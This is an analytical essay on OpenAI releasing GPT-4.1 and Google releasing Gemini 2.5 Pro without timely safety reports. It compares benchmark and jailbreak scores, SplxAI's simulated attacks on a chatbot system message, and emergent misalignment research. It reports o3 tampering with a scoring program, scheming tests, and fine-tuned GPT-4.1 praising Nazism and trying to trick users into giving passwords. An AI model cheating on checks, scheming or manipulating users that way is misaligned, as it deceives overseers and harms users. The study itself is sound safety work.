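| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions over a long conversation) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |

GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 35 in competition mathematics. Its results against GPT-4.5 are mixed, and it loses to the two reasoning models more often than it beats them, by wide margins in mathematics. But it beats all four on SWE-bench Verified, the result OpenAI put first in its post. (The post gives its lead over GPT-4.5 on that test as 26.6 points, but the scores listed there put it at 16.6.) OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems. Counting those as failures lowers GPT-4.1's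 score to 52.1%, still the highest of the five.

OpenAI had also used that test in the GPT-4.5 card as part of its testing for dangerous capabilities, since a model that can do an engineer's work may also be able to speed up AI research. In version 2 of the framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Solving about half of a set of known software bugs is far below that threshold, but it is still an advance in an area OpenAI tracks, and "overall" comparisons tend to hide such advances.

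Outsiders already knew that at least one OpenAI product was better at this. In the GPT-4.5 card, deep research had solved 68% of the same set, though as an agent it may have had a different test set-up. Some rivals were ahead of GPT-4.1 too. OpenAI compared it only with its own models, but Mowshowitz noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led MultiChallenge with 51.9%, compared with GPT-4.1's 38.3%. Nobody could seriously have called GPT-4.1 the most powerful model in the industry, which is the bar in the White House text if "current" refers to release day.

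The comparison with o3 is less convincing as a reason for the April decision, because o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1. Developers who received GPT-4.1 on 14 April could not yet check whether it was weaker than o3. OpenAI presumably could, since it must have had o3 nearly ready, but its spokesperson did not mention o3 in the statement to TechCrunch. Anyone could test both models by the time Heidecke made the comparison in May.

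He was very probably right. GPT-4.1 already trailed the older o1 and o3-mini on most of the reasoning tests. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, one commenter also quoted Will Brown's view that GPT-4.1 is "o3 without reasoning", and pointed to the two models' prices and training cutoff. That is a guess, but if it is correct, o3's test results are unusually relevant to GPT-4.1.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that neither model reached High in any of the three tracked areas. If GPT-4.1 is weaker than o3 in each area, it did not reach High either. This is a much better argument than the one about the word "frontier", because it concerns danger directly and refers to tests that people can read about. However, it was not available to the public on 14 April, and it still depends on the assumption that a model with lower general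 scores also scores lower in biology and hacking.

Heidecke's other two points are true but support his argument less. GPT-4.1 took in text and images and produced text, so it added no new kind of input or output, and people used it through the same interface as before. But it accepted up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at a time, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI advertised it as considerably more effective for agents that act on a user's behalf. People could therefore give it much more to do.

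### What critics objected to

Mowshowitz agreed that GPT-4.1 added very little risk to what was already on the market, and he assumed that OpenAI's testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini. But he objected to having to assume this. He did not know whether OpenAI had applied the safeguards from its other models to GPT-4.1, or whether they worked there. A sentence from OpenAI stating that it had run its usual tests and found no added risk would have partly answered his complaint, and he disliked the precedent of leaving out even that.

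Mowshowitz also pointed out that a model can create new risks by being cheaper or faster, even if it is no more capable, because some harmful uses only become practical or profitable below a certain price. For example, a scammer who has to send a million tailored messages to find one victim would benefit more from a cheaper, faster model than from one that is better at competition mathematics. GPT-4.1 was 26% cheaper than GPT-4o for a typical query. GPT-4.1 mini cost 83% less than GPT-4o and responded in about half the time, and OpenAI said that it matched or exceeded GPT-4o on tests of intelligence. A definition of "frontier" based only on the highest capability doesn't account for this kind of change. It is unknown how much the change mattered for GPT-4.1, and Mowshowitz did not think the model was dangerous.

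Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, objected to how OpenAI had presented GPT-4.1. SplxAI attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and his team had run its own tests of the model. He told CyberScoop, in *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses. Many of those businesses would therefore switch, and he thought OpenAI should have expected this when it decided what to publish. On this view, a company should publish a report because many people will rely on a model, largely regardless of how it ranks against its rivals, which fits the phrase "major deployments" better than "frontier model".

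Later in April, an OpenAI spokesperson replied to CyberScoop by pointing to version 2 of the framework, with its focus on severe harms and its rule about a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The spokesperson also referred to the company's 2023 post on AI governance, which contains the scope clause of the White House commitments.

The clause on thresholds is the stronger defence, but it covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A system card also includes results on jailbreaks, invented facts, bias and the tasks for which a model is unsuitable. In February OpenAI had said that the cards were meant to inform readers about such things. A bank or a school would want to know about these faults before using a model, even one that was nowhere near able to help anyone build a weapon.

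The White House clause offers a different defence, but on the reading that favours OpenAI, the company would not have owed a card for GPT-4.5 either. That reading therefore would not explain why OpenAI published a card for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-4.1.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a related complaint about the framework. He was broadly happy with the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Under the old version, OpenAI had promised to run its danger tests on copies of a model that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, such as work on biological weapons. This gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve. In version 2, OpenAI says only that it might do such fine-tuning depending on how much access users will have, for example if it releases a model's weights. None of the twelve entries in the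 list of changes at the end of the document plainly states that OpenAI dropped the earlier promise. Adler wrote on X that people could reasonably disagree about whether these tests are necessary, and that dropping a commitment is better than keeping it and ignoring it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about what it had dropped.

His complaint applies to GPT-4.1 because the old promise was still in force when the model came out. The promise to track persuasion was also in force, and OpenAI removed it from the framework the next day. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. GPT-4.5 had been the most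 persuasive model OpenAI had tested, but the company published no persuasion results for GPT-4.1, which replaced it in the API.

### What OpenAI had tested and what it had published

OpenAI may have run every test in its framework on GPT-4.1 before 14 April, even though it published no report. It may also have decided that the model was out of scope and run only routine checks. Under version 2 of the framework, the results for each model in scope go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, but that report is internal, so outsiders would not know whether it exists.

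The *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) reports OpenAI's results on four kinds of test: whether a model complies with requests for forbidden content, whether jailbreaks work on it, how often it gets facts wrong, and whether it correctly prioritises conflicting instructions from different sources. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 among the models covered. OpenAI had therefore run tests of this sort on GPT-4.1 by 14 May at the latest, and people could now compare its results with those of other models. A system card normally supplies such figures on release day, but these came a month later.

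OpenAI said the hub gave "a subset" of its safety results and that it would update them from time to time, whereas system cards give the figures at launch. None of the hub's four kinds of test measures whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks or speed up AI research. On those subjects, the argument relied entirely on Heidecke's comparison with o3. Unlike a system card, the hub also doesn't explain why the company judged a model safe to release.

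There is a reasonable case for not writing a full card for every model. OpenAI said in version 2 that it could now improve its models more often and with less training, and that its testing had to keep up. A company that releases a slightly better model every few weeks could spend much of its safety staff's time on nearly identical documents. But OpenAI responded to the faster pace with automated tests that it can run on each model in scope. Once it has those results, reporting them in a page or two would take little time and would not require anything like the months of expert work behind the largest cards.

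OpenAI published results for GPT-4.5 in every risk category, along with the findings of two outside testers. It then told developers that GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks for much less money, and that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July. Developers who replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 moved from a model with public results on biological weapons and hacking to one without them.

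## Whether a less capable model is safer: tests of GPT-4.1

OpenAI's best argument about GPT-4.1 was that the model did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This assumes, though the company never said so, that a model no more capable than a tested one is also no more dangerous. Lower capability limits the worst harm a model can do, but not how often it does lesser harm, which also depends on how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards hold and how many people use it.

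### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Behaviour, which researchers often call propensity, is what it tends to do without such pressure. Safeguards are measures that keep users from getting harmful help from the model, such as refusal training and filters that screen conversations.

Testers often measure what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. Apollo Research ordered o3 to sabotage another AI model to see whether it could. OpenAI explained in the o3 system card that such a test measures how good the model is at sabotage, not whether it tends to try. Apollo also tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against the wishes of the people it works for. GPT-4.5 scored higher on these tests than GPT-4o and lower than o1, which is roughly their order of capability. But o3, a more capable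 model than o1, schemed less. However, METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts, and on one task o3 tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 runs. Nobody could therefore have worked out whether GPT-4.1 schemed or cheated more than o3 just from knowing that it was less capable.

The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report test results from before and after they add safeguards, including how well the safeguards resist attack. The paper's comparison of existing models is only a proof of concept, but the reasoning is sound, because a weak model with poor safeguards and a strong model with good ones can look equally safe to someone who sees only one kind of result.

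Price and speed matter too, as Mowshowitz argued. Roughly, the expected harm from a model is the number of uses, multiplied by the share that are harmful, multiplied by the damage per harmful use. Capability limits only the last of these. If the price per attempt falls by 83%, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, a fraudster with a fixed budget can make almost six times as many attempts. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, that means almost six times as many victims on average.

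That calculation applies to spam and fraud but not to weapons, where a low price doesn't help if the model lacks the knowledge. The number of users also rose for reasons unrelated to crime. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, it made GPT-4.1 mini the default model for everyone, including people on the free plan.

### OpenAI's own scores

In the table below, GPT-4.1's scores come from VentureBeat's account of OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub. The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from OpenAI's February system card for GPT-4.5, and those for o3 come from its April system card. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

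| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (jailbreaks from the research literature) | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.97, on a more lenient measure |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Following the system message when a user contradicts it | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Refusing forbidden requests, standard set | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00, by category |
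| Refusing forbidden requests, harder set | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| PersonQA (accuracy on facts about people) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

StrongReject scores on the hub ranged from 0.23 to 0.85, according to eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025), so no model listed there did worse than GPT-4.1. Because the score counts only the most effective jailbreaks, it is a rough guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

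o3's score of 0.97 is not directly comparable because OpenAI used a different measure in o3's card. o1 also scored 0.97 on that measure, but had scored 0.87 on the stricter one in February. The hub used the stricter measure and its highest score was 0.85, so o3 must have scored at least 0.12 lower there. VentureBeat still placed o3 ahead of GPT-4.1, along with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that is no more capable than GPT-4.1.

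GPT-4.1 did much better on jailbreaks written by human testers, scoring within a point of GPT-4o. VentureBeat took this as a sign that the model was robust in typical use. That reading is fair for most users, since few know the most effective attacks, but a company worried about determined attackers should give more weight to the lower score.

The third test concerns the instruction hierarchy, which sets the priority of the instructions a model receives. A business that builds a chatbot writes standing instructions, called a system message, that should override whatever a user types. When the two conflicted, GPT-4.1 followed the system message 71% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o and less often than o3. In a later account of the same test, OpenAI (2025) explained that human testers had developed the conversations by probing particular models for weaknesses, and that it then replayed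 them to other models. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 disobeys 29% of the time in ordinary use.

Small differences in the table mean little because OpenAI updates its models between reports. For example, o1's score on the instruction hierarchy rose from 0.78 in February to 0.85 in April. The gap of 0.14 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on StrongReject is harder to explain by such updates. It is also odd if capability is supposed to predict safety. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on every capability benchmark discussed earlier and was slightly better at refusing plain requests for forbidden content, but it was easier to jailbreak.

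GPT-4.1 did worse than o3, the model OpenAI chose for its comparison, on both jailbreak tests, the harder refusals and the instruction hierarchy. A likely reason is that OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think about its safety rules before they answer a request that might be unsafe. The reasoning that makes o3 more intelligent therefore also helps protect it, and GPT-4.1 answers without such reasoning. The comparison with o3 is good evidence that GPT-4.1 was less capable, but not that its safeguards were as strong.

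### Outside tests of the model as sold

Eight days after the launch, SplxAI published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), the first detailed comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The company set up a fictional financial adviser, gave both models the same system message and ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks in 11 categories, including data theft, phishing, harmful content and off-topic requests. It wrote the system message with its own tool, which adds explicit instructions for resisting attack.

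With the original system message, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-4o according to the summary of SplxAI's article, and three times as often according to the body. SplxAI then lightly edited the message to follow OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1, and the results got worse. With the edited message, GPT-4.1 carried out nearly 30% of requests outside the chatbot's job, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o. Finally, SplxAI wrote a new message from scratch for GPT-4.1, which then rejected most of the attacks. SplxAI did not test GPT-4o with that message.

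SplxAI's explanation is that GPT-4.1 takes instructions more literally. GPT-4o tends to infer what a financial chatbot should not do, whereas GPT-4.1 needs to be told, and nobody can list every unwanted task in advance. OpenAI's prompting guide supports this, as it describes the model as following instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors". The explanation also fits the hub scores reasonably well, because a model can be slightly better than GPT-4o at obeying a clear rule that a user contradicts but worse at guessing a rule that the business never stated.

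There are good reasons to treat the numbers with caution. SplxAI sells this kind of testing and the tool it used to strengthen the system message, so it benefits from finding that businesses must test before they upgrade. It has not published the full list of scenarios, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. It also began with a system message suited to GPT-4o. The failures it illustrates are mild: a financial chatbot writes some code, answers a trivia question or converts units.

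Better-placed testers examined GPT-4.1 that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. OpenAI similarly found that the reasoning models tended to do best across the tests, and that o3 was robust in a range of Anthropic's scenarios. It also accepted that Anthropic had found room for improvement in how readily OpenAI's models went along with misuse.

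Reasoning did not prevent every problem, since o4-mini did relatively badly on OpenAI's tests of scheming. Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models and designed the scenarios to be difficult, and OpenAI warned against reading the results as real-world rates of misbehaviour. Still, the results were evidence about a version of GPT-4.1 that the testers had not trained further, and they came from a competitor that knew how to run such tests. They arrived more than four months after the model's release.

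### Emergent misalignment

The most striking results for GPT-4.1 come from fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o behaved badly on a wide range of subjects after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. The group, which includes Owain Evans of the Berkeley research organisation Truthful AI, extended the work to GPT-4.1 and other models. The fullest account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*.

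The researchers fine-tuned each model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what someone who feels bored might try. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, recommended crimes or argued that AI should enslave humans.

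To count misaligned answers, the team had GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. They discarded incoherent answers and classed anything below 30 as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave them about 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 50%. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't predict how often a fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers in daily work.

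Control experiments help show what causes the effect. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not develop the problem, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself. Another control distinguishes the effect from a loss of safeguards. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but offered harmful ideas unprompted, while models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did not become malicious in general.

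According to AiNews, Evans also told TechCrunch in 2025 that his team had seen a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 try to trick users into revealing their passwords, which was a new behavior. The model did not do this when it was trained on secure code.

Others have since reproduced the basic effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Chinese Qwen models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on secure code and after fine-tuning on insecure code. With 30 answers to each of the same eight questions, alignment fell in all four models after insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar result in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other everyday subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. A business might therefore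 cause misalignment by accident if it fine-tuned a model on its own records without noticing the errors in them.

A business might not notice the misalignment either. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of the insecure code and examples of good assistant behaviour. The models seemed well behaved on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a system message set up a coding task. With that message, models trained on more insecure code gave more misaligned answers.

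This research has less clear implications for capability. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports in its supplement that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 mini, almost absent in GPT-4o-mini and very weak in GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that a model has to be fairly capable to infer bad intentions from examples. If so, weaker models are safer in this one respect, which partly supports OpenAI's premise. But GPT-4.1 was both more capable and more susceptible than GPT-4o, the model most customers were replacing.

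*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is more sceptical. It confirms the effect in GPT-4o, where the largest change was a rise of 23 percentage points on a test of deception. Across the models it compared, however, those that were best aligned at the start tended to deteriorate most, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after controlling for model size. This may only mean that some models are more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Until researchers settle the cause, nobody can predict from a new model's capability ranking how it will respond, so someone has to test it.

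### What lower capability does rule out

None of these experiments shows that GPT-4.1 could cause a catastrophe. Most measure the model's willingness to say or do harmful things, but causing a catastrophe also takes skill. If GPT-4.1 was weaker in each dangerous skill than o3, which was below the High threshold, an attacker who got past every safeguard would still have had less help than o3 could give. In that case, a score of 0.23 on StrongReject makes little difference to the risk of the severe harms covered by the Preparedness Framework.

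The emergent misalignment results also come from a version of GPT-4.1 that had been fine-tuned on bad examples, which OpenAI did not sell, so the 50% rate does not describe GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT. An attacker who wants a malicious chatbot has little need of such an indirect method.

A less capable model is not necessarily safer when the harms fall short of catastrophe. People use chatbots for fraud, harassment and dangerous advice, none of which requires a frontier model. For these harms, a moderately capable model that is cheap, popular and easy to jailbreak can be worse than a more capable one with strong safeguards. OpenAI had reported on risks of this kind in its system card for GPT-4.5.

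### What a card could have contained on release day

OpenAI could have published a system card on 14 April with every score in the GPT-4.1 column of the table. It wrote on the hub that it includes these tests in its system cards and uses them when deciding whether to release a model. A program grades the refusal tests, so they need no new round of human testing. With these scores, a business about to replace GPT-4o could have seen that GPT-4.1 was much weaker on StrongReject and added its own filters.

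The card could also have warned customers that GPT-4.1 reads instructions more literally. The launch post did not tell them that they might need to rewrite their system messages, and OpenAI gave this advice only in the prompting guide, which came out after the launch. The card could not have included SplxAI's figures, since SplxAI tested the model after it went on sale. It could realistically have included tests for scheming, because Apollo had run them on GPT-4.5 and o3. The exchange with Anthropic came too late, but OpenAI could have asked an outside tester to look at misuse before the release.

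It would be harsh to blame OpenAI for not reporting the 50% rate. Nature received the paper on 18 April 2025, four days after GPT-4.1 went on sale. The researchers had already described the effect in GPT-4o by then, and OpenAI, which sells fine-tuning as a service, could have repeated the experiment on the new model with 6,000 training examples and eight questions. But the discovery was recent and surprising, and a company could reasonably not have tested for it in its routine checks that spring.

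## Gemini 2.5 Pro and other late reports: whether an "experimental" version counts as released

On 25 March 2025, almost three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, Google released a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without one. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google presented it as its most capable model so far and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google argued that the model card could wait because this version was only "experimental". It could hardly have argued that the model was behind the frontier after making those claims.

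Google's boast about benchmarks was mostly justified. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the March version scored 84.0% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 80.2% for xAI's Grok 3 and 78.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, it scored 18.8% and Claude scored 8.9%. Claude was better at fixing real software problems, scoring 70.3% to Gemini's 63.8%. Google took its rivals' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards, so the test conditions varied. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini on several of these tests, but it came out on 16 April, the day Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card. Gemini was therefore arguably the strongest model available to the public for the whole time it had no card.

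Nolan and Kahn judged that the White House commitments almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, even under the commitments' narrow definition of a frontier model. Google's defence therefore depended on whether the experimental version counted as released.

### Three months from launch to full report

Google gave two explanations in early April. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because it was an experimental release. According to TIME's later summary of her account, Google releases an experimental version in a limited way, collects user feedback and improves the model, then publishes a model card when it launches the production version. Doshi also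 said that Google had already run its safety tests.

| Date in 2025 | Days after launch | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public with no safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | Told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Published the first, short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Updated the card with a 17-page document that included specific test results |
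| 9 May | 45 | Updated the card again to cover a newer version of the model |
| Late June | About 90 | Published a longer technical report |
| By 29 August | 157 | Named some of its outside testers to TIME |

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives the length of the first model card as six pages, while TIME gives it as eight. Only a brief section covered safety tests. Google left out detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. PauseAI pointed out that Google also did not mention testing by outsiders.

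Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. He thought the gaps suggested that Google had not finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or even three weeks later. He said Google might instead have completed the tests but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users.

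Google's statements point to the second explanation but don't rule out the first. The spokesperson mentioned two kinds of testing before release. Staff carry out development evaluations during and after training, and people outside the development team use assurance evaluations to inform the release decision. In the card, Google describes its tests for the most severe dangers separately, under its safety framework. The spokesperson's list may have been incomplete, but neither the spokesperson's statement nor Doshi's establishes whether, by 25 March, Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself for help with weapons and hacking.

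Google also wrote in the card that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. This does not establish whether Google finished testing Gemini 2.5 before releasing it, or released it based on the old results and finished the new tests afterwards. Google could have made this clear by dating the test results.

### What counts as a release

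Software companies often bring out a product in stages. An experimental version is an early one that the company may change or withdraw at short notice. A preview is closer to the finished product, and a generally available version is one the company expects customers to rely on. These labels help businesses decide whether to build on a model by indicating how stable it will be, but they do not determine how many people can use it. In the everyday sense, a company has released a model once the public has access to it, whatever the label.

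Google did not use the labels consistently. In a footnote to the May card, it said it would now call the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" instead of "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". The model had no card when it was labeled experimental in March, received one as a preview in April, and was labeled experimental again by May. PauseAI also described the April preview as essentially the same model as the March one. The April change of label was a product decision that left the risk to the public much the same.

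That risk depends on who has access, on what terms and with what safeguards. Doshi described experimental releases as limited, but Google had offered the model to all free Gemini users a few days before she spoke. TIME put their number in the hundreds of millions. Google said on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model into more people's hands "asap".

The terms of access may have reduced the risk a little. In mid-April, Kahn and Nolan wrote that the preview was available through two Google products, AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits on what users could do, and that Google was making it widely available to American college students. Depending on what the limits were, they might have slowed a spammer who needed thousands of answers, but they would have done little against someone who needed one good answer about a weapon.

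Google's model card lists the same safeguards for the March and May versions, including filtered training data, training on human feedback and safety filters in its products. Nothing in the card indicates that users of the experimental version had extra protection because it was an experiment.

A reasonable form of Google's argument is that users find faults a company's own testers miss, and that an early version may change so much that a report on it would soon be out of date. Google also runs Gemini on its own computers, so it can withdraw a faulty version, although it can't undo harm already done. If Google had given the model to a few hundred known testers and watched how they used it, few people would have expected a full public report.

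But the May card undermines the point about reports going out of date, because it indicates that a report on the March model would still have been mostly current six weeks later. Google largely relied on its tests of the March version to conclude that the newer one, dated 6 May, was not dangerous. It repeated only some of the hacking tests and assessed child safety again.

OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-4.5 on the day it released the model, even though GPT-4.5 was a "research preview" with a far smaller audience than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is another reason to doubt that a trial version has to be released without a report.

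### What Google found when it published the tests

In the expanded card, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the critical capability levels (CCLs) in its safety framework. A CCL is the level of capability at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. Google sets alert thresholds well below the CCLs as an early warning. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the corresponding CCL.

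Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the CCLs. It did reach the alert threshold for the first level of "cyber uplift", which concerns how much a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Google took this as a sign that its models might reach that level in the foreseeable future, so it began a plan to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

In the tests behind the warning, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. On a broader benchmark, it solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. It could do most of what would be expected of a beginner but had only limited success with difficult problems.

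Google correctly inferred from Gemini 2.0's tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro would stay below every CCL. But outsiders couldn't have learned of the alert from those older tests, and they heard about it only 34 days after the public got the model. A security team at a bank, for example, might have wanted to know in March that a free model had become noticeably better at hacking. It isn't clear that the delay harmed anyone.

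Experts found that the model gave accurate and detailed technical information on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but did not consistently help with the most difficult steps. Google noted that the model's answers were more detailed than Gemini 2.0's, though people could already get much of the same information from the older model. For chemical weapons, Google left open-ended assessments, in which experts judge long answers, to outside testers. But Google reported only its internal tests in the section on weapons, so that section left out the outside testers' findings on chemical weapons.

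The results on everyday safety are harder to interpret. Google reported them only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from two generations earlier. The March version's rate of breaking safety rules was 7.0 percentage points lower in text conversations and 0.8 points lower when it answered questions about images. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell whether the model broke the rules often or hardly ever. Google said that the assurance evaluations had found "low violation rates", but didn't give the rates. The table also covers only automated tests and leaves out human red-teaming, one of the things Bankston had asked for.

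The expanded card was still a large improvement on the first one. After the April update, readers could see how Google had judged the most severe risks and could disagree. Before that, they had little more than the company's assurance that it had tested the model.

### A full report "once per model family"

Google planned to publish a detailed technical report only "once per model family", meaning once for each generation of models, such as the Gemini 2.5 series, and to issue shorter model cards in between. It planned to publish the next report once the 2.5 series was generally available.

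The plan makes some sense because models in the same family have a lot in common, and separate long reports would repeat much of it. Google can also update a card quickly when it wants to. It revised the Gemini 2.5 Pro card three days after the date of the May version, adding new results on hacking.

The main problem is that the first model in a new family, usually the one outsiders know least about, goes longest without a full report under this plan. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the wait was about three months, during which rivals released new models and Google replaced the March version. By the time a family report appears, many readers will want to know about a newer model.

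Bankston raised a different objection, that the plan might mean Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions of its models, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity. Further training can make a model behave very differently, so a report on the original may be a poor guide to the fine-tuned version. He was guessing, since Google had not said how it would treat such versions.

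The research on emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 supports his general point, although those researchers chose harmful training examples on purpose and Google would presumably choose good ones. A more likely problem with a specialised Gemini model is that it would become more capable in one dangerous area. For example, a version adapted for cybersecurity would start from a model that had already reached an alert threshold for hacking.

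A new version of a model can improve in some areas and get worse in others, as the May version did to a small degree. Google had improved its coding, and its score on one programming benchmark rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, but its scores in science, mathematics and factual knowledge all fell slightly. On the broader hacking benchmark, it solved two more medium tasks and one fewer easy task, which could be chance. Google retested the model's hacking ability because of the earlier alert and found that it had not reached the CCL. For a change this small, an updated card was enough. For larger changes, the plan depends on Google issuing an updated card every time, but in the April and May statements Google said only that cards "may be updated from time-to-time".

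### The letter from UK parliamentarians

The strongest political reaction came from Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. PauseAI (2025) called a protest for 30 June outside the company's London offices, asking Google to define deployment properly and set a timetable for its safety reports. The group asked only that Google keep its existing promises. Its volunteers then emailed their MPs to ask them to sign an open letter.

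PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive, came out on 29 August with the signatures of 60 parliamentarians, a number that has since risen to 63. They came from more than ten parties and included MPs, peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among them were the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and made three demands:

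- Google should define "deployment" in line with common understanding, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all its future models.
- For each release, it should state which government agencies and independent groups took part in testing, and exactly when.

The critics rejected the "experimental" defence, arguing that a frontier system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME that Google was behaving like a car maker that sells a vehicle and asks customers to report when the brakes fail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had made a similar comparison in April. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google said it had tested the model before release, and the critics had no evidence of a fault as serious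 as failed brakes. It describes the customers' position better, since they had to take Google's word about the tests.

The signatories' proposed definition of deployment is easy to apply, because anyone can check whether a model is open to the public. It would not cover a large trial with selected customers or use of a powerful model inside the company, where some risks also arise. The signatories wanted a timeline but did not insist on a report on the day of release, so a promise to publish within a month might have satisfied them. Some delay could even help if it stopped testers from rushing. Under a one-month deadline, Google's first card would have been on time, but the most important results would have been a few days late.

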